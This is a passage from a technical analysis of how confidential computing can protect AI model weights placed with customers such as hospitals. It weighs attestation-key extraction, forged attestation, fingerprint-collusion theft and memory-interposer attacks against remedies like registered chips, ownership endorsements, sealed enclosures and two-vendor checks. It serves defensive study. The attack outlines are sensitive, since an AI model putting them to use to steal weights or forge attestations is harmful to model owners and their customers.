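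Some people who have worked on the technology defend a narrower purpose for it. The Ritual engineer's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who thinks it was a mistake to try to exclude the host from the parties a customer trusts. Glaze values confidential computing because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive. A large cloud company also has a strong reason not to attack its customers, since one whistleblower could ruin its business.

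The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents and workable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around such measures, including bribing technicians, altering equipment during delivery, and using government power to compel access. But each of these involves other people and some risk of discovery.

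These safeguards don't help when the customer owns the building. The hospital can open the server without getting past a guard or explaining why, and its reputation suffers only if someone finds out.

### How one key can expose other customers' copies

A host that attacks its own server steals one copy of the model. Extracting an Intel attestation key can do wider damage, because whoever holds the key can sign reports for software running on any computer, including one with no TEE. If the company releases weights to any genuine Intel processor, a thief could buy one server, extract its key at home, and pose as a well-protected data centre.

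The risk grows with the number of sites. If a company has 50 licensees, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of extracting the key from each licensee's server, the chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Separate encryption keys for each customer do not solve this on their own. A thief with another customer's encrypted file could impersonate that customer's server and ask for the matching key. The stolen copy would carry the other customer's fingerprints, so the owner would accuse the wrong party. The thief could also collect several copies with different fingerprints and compare their answers to find the fingerprints. The defences against collusion described earlier assume a small number of dishonest customers, but one thief with a forged identity could collect as many copies as a large group.

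The remedy is to release each copy only to a registered processor, as described earlier. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to the identifier of the chip it came from. An attacker who steals a key can use it to lie about the software but not to impersonate another chip, so each stolen key exposes at most one customer's copy.

Published attacks on AMD have been more limited than those on Intel's SGX and TDX. Battering RAM forged the attestation report of only the machine it was attached to, and TEE.fail extracted a program's keys but not the chip's attestation key. According to *TEE Anchor*, SGX and TDX are more exposed because they keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

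### Attestation tied to known machines

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that vendors tacitly assume that the data centre is trustworthy, and that customers should be able to check this. Ordinary attestation shows what software is running but not where. An engineer at Ritual notes in an essay that a TDX report from a server at the hosting company OVH looks the same as one produced in an attacker's garage.

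Several schemes add this missing information. In most of them, someone signs a statement that a particular chip belongs to a particular organisation, and the verifier compares the chip identifier in that statement with the one in the attestation report.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's certificates | Microsoft | In use |
| Google's confidential host registry | Google | In use for Intel TDX |
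| AMD's VLEK signing keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Offered to cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner of an SGX or TDX machine | Software released, standard still in draft |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Members who inspect machines in person | In use on a small scale |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a security chip in the server | Prototype |
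| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for Intel, AMD or Arm chips | Prototype |

Google's registry is the easiest to use. According to Flashbots, which builds blockchain infrastructure, anyone can look up a chip's identifier to see whether the chip belongs to Google. Flashbots has added this lookup to its own verification software.

Intel's scheme is open to smaller organisations. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a named owner controls a given machine. If the owner does a factory reset, the machine's identifier changes, which cancels earlier statements. A company that buys a server to place with a customer can reset it so that a key stolen during delivery no longer works.

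Proof of Cloud relies on witnesses. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, reports that the first ceremony covered five machines at OVH and Leaseweb. Phala, another member and the company behind dstack, says it now binds each server to a registered hardware identifier. Inspecting every processor in person would be slow for a large cloud company.

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which checks the host's claim about which machine it is using. It compares the TEE's measurements with those recorded by a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and rejects reports assembled from two different machines. It works on Intel TDX but not yet on AMD, which doesn't record measurements after launch. A report from the security chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, whereas *TEE Anchor* adds about 5 milliseconds to each attestation, but neither delay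 matters to an owner who attests a server once a day.

All of these schemes move trust to whoever guards the machine. They help an owner who runs a model in a rented data centre and wants proof that it is there, but they cannot protect a model from a hospital that keeps the server on its own premises. An owner who doesn't trust a customer with the hardware could put the server in a nearby data centre run by an independent company, have that company endorse the machine, and connect it to the customer by a private line. The customer would lose little speed, but some customers will not allow their data to leave the building.

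### Tamper-evident enclosures

If a server must stay on the customer's premises, the model owner can seal the case. A tamper-evident seal deters a customer who expects inspections, but it can't bring back stolen weights. To prevent the theft, the enclosure would have to erase the keys when opened, as some payment terminals do, and it would need a battery so that the customer couldn't disable it by unplugging the server.

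Confidential servers do not come with physical protection as standard. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building it into its Versal line, which consists of specialised programmable chips, not the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. Protection inside the chip would also leave the memory modules exposed to an interposer, which never touches the processor.

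Sealing also makes repairs harder. Memory modules fail, and each replacement would need a trusted technician and a new attestation. An owner with a few valuable installations might accept this, but it would be expensive across hundreds of sites.

A confidential GPU's memory has no slot where a host could insert an interposer, but the decryption key and, during loading, the weights pass through the CPU's memory.

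### Restoring freshness

A design that restored freshness would address the cause of these attacks. The counters in the first SGX processors changed the ciphertext on every write, which defeats the dictionaries behind WireTap and TEE.fail. They also let the processor detect stale data, which defeats the replays behind Battering RAM and DDRop.

No current server processor does this. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that can cover large memories without losing these guarantees, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware in 2026 as unrealistic. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. An owner should require it where possible because it protects a running virtual machine from its neighbours, but DDRop shows that it does not replace freshness.

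### Requiring two vendors

An owner could also require TEEs from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one is not enough for an attack to succeed. Whether this helps depends on what the owner wants to protect.

Requiring agreement between machines from two vendors makes signed records harder to forge. Suppose the two sides in an ownership dispute run the same fingerprint test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the judge accepts the result only if both agree. If each machine had an independent 5% chance of producing a forged record, the chance of two forgeries would be 0.25%. Different parties should hold the machines, because a host with physical access to both could attack them one after the other.

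Using TEEs from two processor makers makes the weights easier to steal if both machines hold them, because a thief can choose the weaker machine. It would protect secrecy only if neither machine ever held the whole model. The machines would have to compute jointly on divided weights using secure multi-party computation, which adds delay and heavy network traffic to every answer. None of the schemes in the table above requires TEEs from two makers.

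When a workload runs on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, the owner checks a signature from each vendor. In the TEE.fail demonstration, both signatures were valid but did not protect the workload, because nothing reliable tied the two chips to the same machine.
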